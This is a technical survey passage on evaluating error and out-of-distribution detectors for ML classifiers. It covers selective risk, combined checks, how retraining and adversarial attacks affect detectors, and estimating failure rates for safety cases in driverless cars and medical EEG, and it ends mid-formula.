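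*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compares several scores on a network that classifies 92.92% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. One score is the entropy of the label probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several labels. Another is the distance between a picture's features and the average features of its predicted class. A third combines these two with the maximum softmax probability. The table shows how many of the 10,000 test pictures were accepted but misclassified.

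| Coverage | Entropy | Distance | All three signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 708 | 708 |
| 90% | 281 | 461 | 286 |
| 80% | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 70% | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 50% | 8 | 48 | 34 |

Using entropy alone to reject a tenth of the pictures removes 60% of the errors. Adding the distance leaves more errors at every coverage level, and four times as many at 50% coverage. Gogulapati suggests, without having tested it, that noise in the distance values changes the ranking of the many pictures on which the network is confident. The experiment used one training run and undisturbed pictures, so distance may still help in fog. The experiment shows that developers should test a combination of signals against its best single component before adopting it.

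The study also distinguishes three figures that developers easily confuse. The target for selective risk was 5%. On 1,000 labelled calibration pictures, the chosen entropy threshold had an upper statistical bound of 4.03%, which justified its use because it was below the target. The error rate observed on the test set was 2.05%. A report that gives only "2%" leaves the reader unsure whether this is a requirement, a guarantee or a measurement.

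Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all coverages. This average depends heavily on the answers with the highest confidence. Suppose a model gets one of ten pictures wrong. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, selective risk is 1 when the system accepts one picture, 1/2 when it accepts two, and so on, with an average of 0.29. Moving the wrong answer down just one place, to the second-highest confidence, lowers the average to 0.19.

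*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of accepted inputs alone. This "generalized risk" is the same quantity as residual hazard. In the example, its average changes from 0.10 to 0.09. Generalized risk also has an advantage for a safety case because it relates to how often the whole system will fail. Developers need both this measure and selective risk, which indicates how far a user can trust an answer the system gives.

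The area under the curve also depends on the software that computes it. Many networks give a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 to a large number of inputs, and a threshold cannot separate inputs with equal scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one program treated each of these tied inputs as a separate step on the curve, which added random noise to the area. Another program let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that a method could reach, which favoured methods that could not reach a low coverage. Two teams should therefore compute their areas with the same program before comparing them.

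The curve treats all rejections alike. Guerin and colleagues note that it cannot represent harm caused by a wrong rejection, such as harm from the drone's parachute landing.

### An unfamiliarity check and a confidence check

A system can make errors because the input is unfamiliar or because a familiar input is hard to classify. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested whether using a separate check for each cause would work better than using either check alone. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their model classifies a patient's EEG as normal or abnormal using two-second pieces of the recording.

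The researchers altered the recordings in ways that can happen in a hospital, such as using a wrong sampling rate, swapping electrodes or applying a different filter. The confidence check used the maximum softmax probability. The unfamiliarity check used a method called Signal in the Noise, which relies on a second model trained to turn random noise into realistic recordings. When run in reverse, that model should turn an ordinary recording into ordinary noise, so unusual noise indicates an unusual recording.

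They set both thresholds using only undisturbed recordings, so that the unfamiliarity check would reject about 1% of ordinary recordings and the confidence check would reject any answer with less than an estimated 60% chance of being right. They then tested the system on ordinary recordings alone, and on an equal mixture of ordinary recordings and copies with double the expected sampling rate. The last column follows from their figures.

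| Checks | Ordinary: coverage | Ordinary: accuracy | Mixture: coverage | Mixture: accuracy | Mixture: residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 0.325 |
| Unfamiliarity | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% | 0.096 |
| Confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% | 0.274 |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% | 0.069 |

The confidence check accounts for nearly all the improvement on ordinary recordings, but it is almost useless on the mixture, because the model is as confident about the disturbed recordings as about the others. Judging by the coverage figures, the confidence check accepted about 90% of the disturbed recordings and 88% of the ordinary ones. The unfamiliarity check accepted about 0.5% of the disturbed ones.

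The availability cost of using both checks on the mixture is about 0.31, of which about 0.27 comes from disturbed recordings that the model happened to classify correctly. The model's accuracy on disturbed recordings was about 54%, close to guessing between two labels. The four-cell test counts lucky guesses as right answers, so it overstates the loss from rejecting inputs that the model can no longer classify reliably. When accuracy under a disturbance is close to chance, developers should report that accuracy next to the availability cost.

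The doubled sampling rate is also an easy case for the unfamiliarity check, which separated it from ordinary recordings with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC was 0.754 for two swapped electrodes and 0.604 for a slightly stronger high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. If these two disturbances also harm the model, accuracy after rejection would probably hold up less well for them. The equal mixture is artificial too, and results for a hospital would depend on how often such faults occur.

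### One score for both checks

Developers who use two checks have to set two thresholds, and a change that improves one check can harm the other. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) found this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* when they trained the same network in two ways. Training with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another, made the network better at recognising that handwritten digits were unfamiliar, but made the network's confidence a worse guide to errors on ordinary pictures.

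To compare such networks, they propose a joint score called DS-F1, where DS stands for double scoring. The system accepts an input only if it passes both thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ordinary and correctly classified, and recall is the share of all ordinary inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

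and DS-F1 is the highest value that any pair of thresholds achieves. For example, suppose that a test set has 800 ordinary and 200 unfamiliar pictures, and the system accepts 700: 630 ordinary ones that it classifies correctly, 40 ordinary ones that it gets wrong, and 30 unfamiliar ones. Precision is 630/700, or 0.90, recall is 630/800, or 0.79, and F1 is 0.84. By this measure, ordinary training was better than CutMix.

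Li and colleagues also report that two scores consistently do better than one. As they prove, the best pair of thresholds can never do worse than the best single threshold, because developers can always reduce two scores to one by setting a threshold so low that everything passes it. The size of the gain is therefore what matters. For a standard network trained on CIFAR-100, adding a second score to the maximum softmax probability raised the best result from 57.0 to 59.2 out of 100 when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training set, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 when they were similar to it.

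The choice of thresholds made a larger difference. In a separate test, the researchers chose the thresholds with one set of unfamiliar pictures and used them on another. The two-score system reached 26.0, and the better of the two one-score systems reached 24.9. With the best thresholds for the new pictures, which nobody would know in advance, the two-score system would have reached 31.9. DS-F1 uses those best thresholds, so it shows the best a system could achieve, which is more than developers should expect in use.

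DS-F1 also counts it as an error whenever the detector accepts an unfamiliar input, even a lorry in fog that the model labels correctly. For corruption tests, developers should instead check whether the model's answer is correct, as in the four-cell test. They can use a joint score to choose between candidate systems, but F1 combines missed errors and false alarms, which a safety requirement usually limits separately.

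### What to put in the report

Developers should report the following figures for undisturbed inputs and for each disturbance at each strength, along with the thresholds and the data they used to set them. The example figures are for the runway system on ordinary images with all three detectors.

| Figure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | Number of inputs, and of separate scenes they come from | 2,212 images of 79 runways |
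| Error rate of the model alone | Wrong / all | 20.2% |
| Safety gain | Wrong and rejected / all | 0.097 |
| Residual hazard | Wrong and accepted / all | 0.105 |
| Availability cost | Right and rejected / all | 0.311 |
| Rejections required by the operating domain | Rejected by the position check / all | 20.5% |
| Coverage | Accepted / all | 59.2% |
| Selective risk | Wrong and accepted / accepted | 17.7% |
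| Share of errors caught | Safety gain / error rate | 48% |
| False-alarm rate | Availability cost / share of right answers | 39% |
| Safety gain from random rejection | Share rejected × error rate | 0.082 |
| Effect on the whole system | Accidents and lost operating time, with and without the detector | Not measured |

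## How robustness and detection affect each other

The results of a joint test apply only to the model, detector and disturbances tested. Retraining the model to withstand fog, for example, changes which errors remain for the detector to catch, and often changes the values the detector measures. A strong disturbance or an attacker can weaken both the model and the detector at once.

### Retraining the model changes the detector

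Many detectors compute their scores from the model's logits or internal features, so the scores can change even when the model's answers stay the same. In the earlier example, the picture of a lorry in clear air had logits of 6 and 2 and an energy score of 6.02, while the one in dense fog scored 2.02. Suppose the developers set the detector to reject pictures that score below 4, then retrain the classifier to resist attacks, which tends to bring the logits closer together. If the picture in clear air now gets logits of 3 and 1, the classifier still outputs "vehicle ahead", but the energy score falls to 3.13 and the detector rejects the picture.

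A new threshold would fix this example, but retraining can also make ordinary and unfamiliar pictures harder to tell apart at any threshold. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured this effect on 56 networks with the same design and training pictures but different training methods. They tested each network with 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar pictures, ranging from objects that resemble the known ones to handwritten digits and synthetic pictures that imitate faults such as sensor failures.

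The table shows some of the results. In adversarial training, the network learns from pictures that an attack has altered within a stated limit. AugMix and PRIME alter the training pictures at random to make the network robust to corruptions. MixUp is similar to CutMix but blends two whole pictures.

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Average AUROC of the detectors |
|---|---|---|
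| Control for adversarial training (no alteration) | 75.9% | 0.89 |
| Adversarial, up to 1 brightness step | 72.1% | 0.86 |
| Adversarial, up to 4 steps | 63.9% | 0.80 |
| Adversarial, up to 8 steps | 54.6% | 0.71 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.90 |
| PRIME | 77.0% | 0.89 |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.84 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.80 |

Training against attacks made detection much worse, but these two methods of training against corruptions hardly affected it. A developer who wants a network to withstand corruptions such as fog therefore need not expect the losses shown in the adversarial rows. MixUp and CutMix raised accuracy but made detection worse. Krumpl and colleagues explain that such methods compress the network's features and narrow the range of its highest logits, which makes ordinary and unfamiliar pictures harder to tell apart.

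Accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of detection performance. Among networks less accurate than the standard one, detection improved with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38), but among more accurate networks the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Most of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, so the first correlation may reflect the training method more than accuracy.

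The best detector also depends on how the network was trained. The combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either the network or the detector alone. For example, the detector ReAct, which clips unusually large values inside the network, works well on the standard network, but other training methods change those values. GRAM, which measures how features in many layers vary together, lost only 1.7 points on average when the researchers moved it from the standard network to others.

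For networks with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as GRAM and KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples. This is good advice for finding unknown objects, but not for catching errors on ordinary pictures, as their own figures show:

| Detector | AUROC: right or wrong answer on an ordinary picture | AUROC: ordinary picture with a right answer or unfamiliar picture | AUROC: ordinary picture with a wrong answer or unfamiliar picture |
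|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| KNN | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM is no better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers who need protection against both unknown objects and ordinary errors can combine GRAM with a confidence check. Bomatter and Gouk combined the two kinds of check for EEG recordings, though they used a different unfamiliarity check instead of GRAM.

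After every retraining, developers should recompute the detector's stored statistics, set its threshold again on held-out data and repeat the joint test. They should also compare several detectors on the new model instead of relying on a ranking from another model. All 56 networks shared one design. A preliminary test on another design agreed with the main finding, but the size of the effects may differ elsewhere.

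If a detector's scores depend only on the picture, they stay the same when the model changes, but the pictures it should reject may change. If retraining makes the car's classifier reliable down to 70 metres, a detector that still rejects every picture below 88 metres raises false alarms between 70 and 88 metres.

### When the remaining errors are harder to catch

Improving a model can also lower the share of its errors that the detector catches. Suppose the car's classifier makes 310 errors on 1,000 pictures taken at a visibility of 70 metres. In 250 of these errors, fog has washed out the whole lorry, and the detector catches 90% of them. In the other 60, another object half hides the lorry, and the detector catches 20%. The developers then train the classifier on more foggy pictures, which removes 200 of the 250 errors involving washed-out lorries.

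| | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: washed out | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Before: half hidden | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Before: total | 310 | 237 | 73 |
| After: washed out | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| After: half hidden | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| After: total | 110 | 57 | 53 |

The classifier's errors fall by 65%, but the errors that the detector misses fall by only 27%. The same detector caught 76% of the old classifier's errors and catches 52% of the new one's. Developers who applied the old rate to the new classifier would expect 26 missed errors, half the real number.

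Retraining can even make the system less safe. If the retrained classifier also misclassifies 30 half-hidden lorries that it used to get right, its total rises to 140 errors, still less than half the original number. But the detector misses 24 of the 30 new errors, so missed errors rise to 77, more than before retraining. If the detector is unchanged and its output depends only on the picture, missed errors can increase only if retraining introduces new errors.

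Experiments do not show that better models always leave harder errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared real systems with an ideal detector that accepts every right answer before it accepts any wrong one. If a model has accuracy a and the system accepts a share c of its inputs, the best possible accuracy on the accepted inputs is:

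- 1, if c is no larger than a;
- a / c, if c is larger than a.

At 70 metres, the car's original classifier classifies 690 pictures correctly, so an ideal detector could accept 600 without error. At 50 metres, the classifier gets only 540 right, so at least 60 of any 600 accepted pictures are misclassified, and the best possible accuracy is 90%. The gap is the difference between this best accuracy and what the system achieves.

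On two sets of photographs, more powerful networks came closer to the ideal than a simple one. The researchers measured confidence with the same network that gave the answers, so a better network could improve both the answers and the confidence scores. The car's input detector, by contrast, gains nothing from a better classifier. Even with confidence scores, the benefit is not certain, since Li and colleagues found that CutMix made confidence a worse guide to errors.

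Some errors are hard to catch because the picture is ambiguous. If grey patches in fog that look alike are lorries in six cases out of ten, a model that always answers "lorry" gives the best available answer and is still wrong in four. A detector can reject all such pictures but cannot pick out the four wrong answers. Rabanser and Papernot tested a network on groups of photographs that people had labelled inconsistently, and found that selective accuracy (accuracy on the pictures the network does not reject) was lower for the groups with more disagreement. As training removes the avoidable errors, ambiguous pictures may account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

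Calibration is a common but often ineffective remedy. It adjusts confidence scores so that answers with a confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. If calibration lowers three scores from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, their order stays the same, so the system still rejects the same picture first. The system can catch more errors without rejecting more pictures only if the order changes. In the researchers' tests, temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all logits by one number, made the confidence scores more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the answers of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

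To find out how an improvement affects the detector, developers can sort the errors by cause before and after retraining and measure what share of each group the detector catches. In the example, they would learn that further training on fog can prevent at most 5 of the 53 missed errors, and that they need a better way to detect half-hidden lorries.

### Disturbances that weaken both

As in the runway experiment with noise, a disturbance that confuses the model can also confuse a detector that relies on the model's features.

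Rabanser and Papernot measured how the gap from ideal rejection changed under such shifts. They used increasingly corrupted small photographs, medical images from a hospital absent from the network's training data, and an artificial data set that they stretched, rotated and moved. The gap widened as the shifts became stronger. They conclude that rejecting uncertain answers no longer isolates the easy inputs, and that the systems become confidently wrong.

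The gap can widen, however, even if the confidence scores separate right and wrong answers as well as before. Suppose the scores of the car's classifier always have an AUROC of 0.85 for telling right answers from wrong ones, with both groups following bell curves of equal width. If the system accepts the 600 most confident of 1,000 answers, the result depends on the classifier's accuracy:

| Condition | Accuracy of the classifier | Errors among the 600 accepted | Gap from ideal rejection |
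|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 96% | About 5 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 70 metres | 69% | About 71 | 12 percentage points |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but it has far more errors to catch at 70 metres. A wider gap is dangerous whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause, so developers should measure the AUROC, which shows how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, at each strength of disturbance. If it stays at 0.85, the scores still work, and the developers can improve the classifier or reject more pictures. The system needs a different detector if the AUROC falls towards 0.5, because the scores no longer separate the answers well.

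Rabanser and Papernot recommend combining confidence-based rejection with a more robust ranking or with a check for the shift itself. For the car, that check could be an input detector that measures contrast. But a contrast detector that uses the same camera as the classifier can fail at the same time. If the camera freezes on a picture of an empty road, the classifier keeps outputting "road clear", and the detector receives a normal picture. To detect the fault, the car needs other information, such as each frame's timestamp or radar data.

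### Testing the detector against an informed attacker

An attacker can alter a picture to make the detector accept a wrong answer, or alter an ordinary picture to make the detector reject it and trigger the fallback. The second attack could make a driverless car stop repeatedly in traffic.

In the earlier adversarial test, the search found alterations that made the car's classifier misclassify 400 pictures. Suppose the detector rejects 380 of these altered pictures, so only 20 new errors get through. This result is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who knows about the detector, because the search didn't try to avoid rejection. A search for alterations that both cause an error and pass the detector might succeed on 200 pictures. The assurance case needs this second count, and a separate count of the ordinary pictures that an attacker can cause the detector to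 reject.

Developers should assume that the attacker knows how the detector works. Someone who buys the car can examine its software or observe which pictures the detector rejects. If the system's safety depends on keeping the detector secret, a leak can invalidate the evidence that the cars on the road are safe.

Recent defences still lose much of their ability to detect unfamiliar pictures under attack. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose a method called ROSS, which can be added to an existing detector without retraining the model. It makes 25 copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and computes the existing score for every copy. It then takes the median m of the 25 scores and their median distance d from m. A high score means that the picture looks familiar, and a large d means that small changes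 to the picture cause large changes in its score. The final score is:

S = min(T, m) + max(0, m − T) × (1 + λ/d)

The median exceeds T for 95% of ordinary pictures, and λ sets the size of the bonus for stable scores. With T = 5 and λ = 0.05, a picture with a median of 6 gets a final score of 6.5 if d is 0.1, but only 6.1 if d is 0.5. A picture with a median of 4 stays at 4 however stable its scores are, because some unfamiliar pictures get stable but low scores.

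Stoica and colleagues compared ROSS with PRO, a defence from 2025 that alters each picture to lower its score before checking whether it is unfamiliar. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar pictures. All three rows start from the same score, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the labels.

| Detector | 4 steps: ordinary pictures made to look unfamiliar | 4 steps: unfamiliar pictures made to look ordinary | 8 steps: ordinary pictures made to look unfamiliar | 8 steps: unfamiliar pictures made to look ordinary |
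|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| With PRO | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| With ROSS | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

An AUROC of 0.04 means the attack has almost reversed the detector's ranking. PRO helps mainly against attacks that lower the score. ROSS performs about equally well whether an attack lowers or raises the score, but at 8 steps it is hardly better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the same version of ROSS scored 0.44 against both attacks at 8 steps, which is worse than guessing.

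The noise added as a defence also makes detection worse when nobody is attacking. More noise gives more protection but hides more of the picture, as these results on CIFAR-10 show. The attack makes unfamiliar pictures look ordinary to the detector.

| Amount of noise | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, 4 steps | AUROC, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
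| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 and call the loss on unaltered pictures minimal. However, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary pictures, the detector accepts 46% of unfamiliar ones at this level, compared with 32% at the lowest noise level. A developer who expects fog every winter but few attacks might reasonably prefer less noise.

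Most of these tests attacked the original score rather than ROSS itself. One test did attack ROSS, with 5 noisy copies instead of 25. This attack was weaker than the standard one, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. Stoica and colleagues argue that the noise is too small to give a specialised attack an advantage. One test on one data set is limited evidence for this, and a better attack may still exist.

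### Proving that an attack cannot get past the detector

Certified detection replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change within a stated limit can make the detector accept a certain input. Interval bounds, which can prove that a classifier's answer stays the same, can also prove this. The small network from the robustness tests computes

s = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, a − b) − 0.2

Suppose a detector rejects any picture for which s lies between −0.6 and 0.6, because the answer is too uncertain. An unfamiliar picture with a = 0.3 and b = 0.2 has s = 0.1, so the detector rejects it. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the first term lies between 0.1 and 0.7 and the second between 0 and 0.3. Then s lies between −0.4 and 0.5, so the detector rejects every picture that the attacker can make from this one.

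Another kind of proof uses the median score of noisy copies of a picture. Stoica and colleagues build on the median smoothing that Chiang and colleagues used in 2020 to certify object detectors. When an attacker changes a picture slightly, the distribution of noisy copies around the new picture overlaps with the distribution around the old one, which limits how far the median score can move. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the new median must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the old scores, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the detector would reject the picture even with the 84th-percentile score, no attack of this size can get it accepted.

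This guarantee is too weak for the attacks in the tables. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, changing every number by 2 brightness steps moves the picture by 0.43, or more than four standard deviations. The upper limit is then beyond the 99.999th percentile, which makes it nearly useless. An attacker who changes every number equally must keep each change below half a step to hold r at 0.1. The proof also assumes that the median is known exactly, but ROSS estimates it from 25 copies and then adds its stability bonus. ROSS reports measured results and does not claim a certified limit.

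### Is it easier to detect an attack than to withstand it?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a reduction that turns a robust detector into a robust classifier that never rejects an input. This limits how much easier it can be to detect that someone has altered a picture than to classify the altered picture correctly.

Suppose a classifier and its detector accept an original picture x and label it correctly. Suppose also that for every picture within a distance ε of x, they either give the correct label or reject. An attacker now changes x by at most ε/2 and presents the altered picture z. The new classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of z until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that picture. This label must be correct:

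1. The original x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds at least one accepted picture.
2. Any picture that the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so the picture is at most ε from x.
3. The detector accepts no wrongly labelled picture within ε of x, so the label is correct.

A detector that protects 90% of pictures against changes of up to 8 steps would therefore yield a classifier that is right on at least 90% under changes of up to 4 steps. Developers can use this to check claims about detectors. If the best known classifiers reach only 70% at 4 steps, a detector that reached 90% at 8 steps would also imply a major advance in classification. The claim may be true, but until someone has attacked the detector thoroughly, it is more likely that the test was weak.

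The reduction does not prove that detection is impossible, or even that it is as hard as classification in practice. The search would have to cover up to 9 values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a small picture, or more than 10^2900 combinations, so a fast detector might exist even where no fast classifier does. The reduction also halves the distance, so a detector could withstand changes of 8 steps even if no classifier can withstand more than 4.

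A construction in the other direction uses this difference. It starts with a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4 steps and builds a system that accepts a picture only if the classifier gives the same label to every picture within 4 steps of it. If an attacker has changed the original by up to 8 steps, some picture halfway between the original and the changed version is within 4 steps of both. The classifier labels this halfway picture correctly, so the system either gives the changed picture the correct label or rejects it. Checking every nearby picture one by one is impossible, but for small networks a formal method can sometimes prove that they all get the same label.

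The reduction also does not apply to dense fog, which exceeds such small limits, or to unknown objects, for which the classifier has no correct label. A detector can be useful against both even if building a robust classifier is not feasible.

Finally, the argument assumes that the attacker can alter everything the detector measures. A sticker on a lorry changes the camera image but may not change the radar signal. If the detector uses both, the developers have to test how hard it is to fool both sensors at once.

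## Estimating how often the combined system fails unnoticed

A joint test gives the residual hazard under each condition. To estimate how often the whole system will fail unnoticed, developers have to weight those results by how often each condition occurs in real use:

rate of unnoticed failures = sum over all conditions of w × e × m

Here w is the share of inputs that come from a condition, e is the model's error rate under that condition, and m is the miss rate, the share of those errors that the detector accepts. The product e × m is the residual hazard under that condition. The values of w come from the operational profile and add up to 1.

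Developers have to multiply within each condition before they average. Suppose the car meets an easy and a hard condition equally often:

| | Easy condition | Hard condition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Residual hazard | 0.1% | 17.1% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the average error rate by the average miss rate gives 5%, but the true rate of unnoticed failures is 8.6% because the detector is worst where the model makes most of its errors. A disturbance that weakens both components produces this pattern. If the two miss rates were swapped, the true rate would be 1.4%, but the product of the averages would still be 5%.

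Developers could instead measure the miss rate on the pooled errors from both conditions, which gives 86%. Multiplying this by the 10% error rate gives the correct 8.6%, but only while the two conditions are equally common. If the hard condition makes up a tenth of real use, the pooled miss rate falls to 64%, and a developer who kept using 86% would overestimate unnoticed failures by about a third.

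### How many tests a claim needs

Developers can also estimate the rate directly. They draw inputs at random from real use, run the model and the detector on each, and count the inputs that the model gets wrong and the detector accepts. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, this chance drops below 5% after 299 tests. Developers who see no such failures in 299 tests can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

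| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million |
| Below one in a billion | About 3 billion |

As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is 3 divided by the rate. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 tests for the 1% claim. Developers have to choose the plan before they start, because someone who keeps testing until the results support the claim will sometimes pass a system that should fail.

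Aviation requires some critical functions to fail no more than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night covers 8.76 million hours a year, so it would need about 340 years without an unnoticed failure to support a claim that it meets the same limit. The developers would also have to leave the model unchanged throughout.

Redundancy can reduce the number of tests needed. If two independent channels each fail less than once in 32,000 inputs, both fail together less than once in a billion, and about 96,000 tests of each channel would support the claims about their individual failure rates. But a shared cause that disables both channels once in a million inputs would make the actual rate of joint failure a thousand times the target, and 96,000 tests would probably not reveal it.

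### A certification proposal with a target of one in a billion

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) addresses the aviation target by proposing certification in two stages. An authority first publicly sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, and the developer then tests the model against them. This order prevents developers from choosing a limit to suit their results.

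In the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, the authority divides a budget of one failure in a billion operating hours among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, and weights each by how often it occurs. This calculation follows the failure-rate formula but leaves out the detector's miss rate.

For the second stage, Levy and Perl use two existing statistical tools. RoMA makes randomly altered copies of one picture and, for each one, records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong label. It fits a bell curve to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and calculates how much of the curve lies in the failure region. gRoMA averages the results for many pictures and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true value.

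Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance for a target of one in a billion and 99% confidence, but they do not give the result. At this confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(4.6 / 2n) for n pictures. Even if every picture gets a perfect score, the margin must shrink to one in a billion, which takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. Testing a million pictures a second would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, but simply counting tests without a failure would still require 4.6 billion tests at the same confidence.

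The proposal has other problems as a way to estimate failures in use:

- The target is a rate per hour, while the tools give a probability per disturbed picture. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so one failure in a billion pictures could mean one in about 28,000 hours.
- According to *gRoMA* (2023), the tool calculates scores only for pictures that the model classifies correctly before any disturbance. The car's classifier gets 40 of 1,000 clear pictures wrong, and none of these would count.
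- On a bell curve, a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the centre. A few thousand samples can show that the middle of the curve fits, but they contain almost no information about values so far out.

Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact counts on small networks. In a test with typing errors on a language model, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44%, and the exact figure was 94.61%. That is a good result for ordinary purposes, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the target.

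The braking example is presented as a proof of concept and contains no measurements. The certificate does not cover inputs outside the agreed range. The proposal relies on a runtime monitor to catch those inputs, but it includes no term for how often the monitor fails.

### Weighting local robustness by the operational profile

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate a classifier's failure rate from many small robustness tests. Their method has four steps:

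1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate the probability that the next input in real use falls in each cell, using kernel density estimation on the recorded inputs.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and measure the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell, add up the products, and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty of the estimates.

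In their running example, the inputs are points in a unit square. They estimate from the data how close points with different labels can be, and divide the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method and apply it to three artificial data sets:

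| Data set | Error rate on the test set | Estimated failure rate | Upper bound (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

All three upper bounds are below the error rate on the test set. If the test set represents real use, its error rate estimates the same quantity as the bounds, so a bound ten times lower is a warning sign. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the classifiers' robustness. Another possible cause is that, in cells that contain no data, the method treats the classifier's most frequent label there as the correct one. With two labels, a classifier that is wrong on 90% of an empty cell therefore counts as wrong on only 10%.

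The bounds may also be too tight, because they follow from the published figures only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound for the running example is about 0.88%, still less than half the error rate on the test set.

The full method rests on seven assumptions:

- Inputs with different correct labels are a minimum distance apart, and the data are sufficient to estimate it.
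- The data represent the operational profile.
- All inputs in a cell smaller than the minimum distance have the same correct label.
- The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
- The estimates for different cells, and of frequency and error rate, are independent.
- When developers can test only a sample of cells, the choice of sample is the main source of uncertainty.

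Dong and colleagues defend these assumptions as practical compromises. They accept that independence is hard to justify but keep it because it makes the mathematics manageable. They also doubt that any equally rigorous method could work with weaker assumptions.

Pictures have far too many possible cells to test them all. For an underwater robot, Dong and colleagues therefore compressed each colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels into eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from these, and tested a random sample of cells. Adversarial training lowered the robot's estimated failure rate. For a ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, which a robustness score alone would not have shown. The researchers warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

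The method does not account for a detector, but developers could include one by running it on every sampled input and counting only errors on the inputs it accepts. The estimate would still cover mainly small variations around recorded pictures. Dense fog changes a picture so much that it usually falls in a different cell, often an empty one.

### A bound that includes the detector

The stop-sign example of Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, gives credit for the detector and allows for use outside the operating domain. Their bound is

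failure rate ≤ p × (1 − q − d) + q × (1 − g)

where

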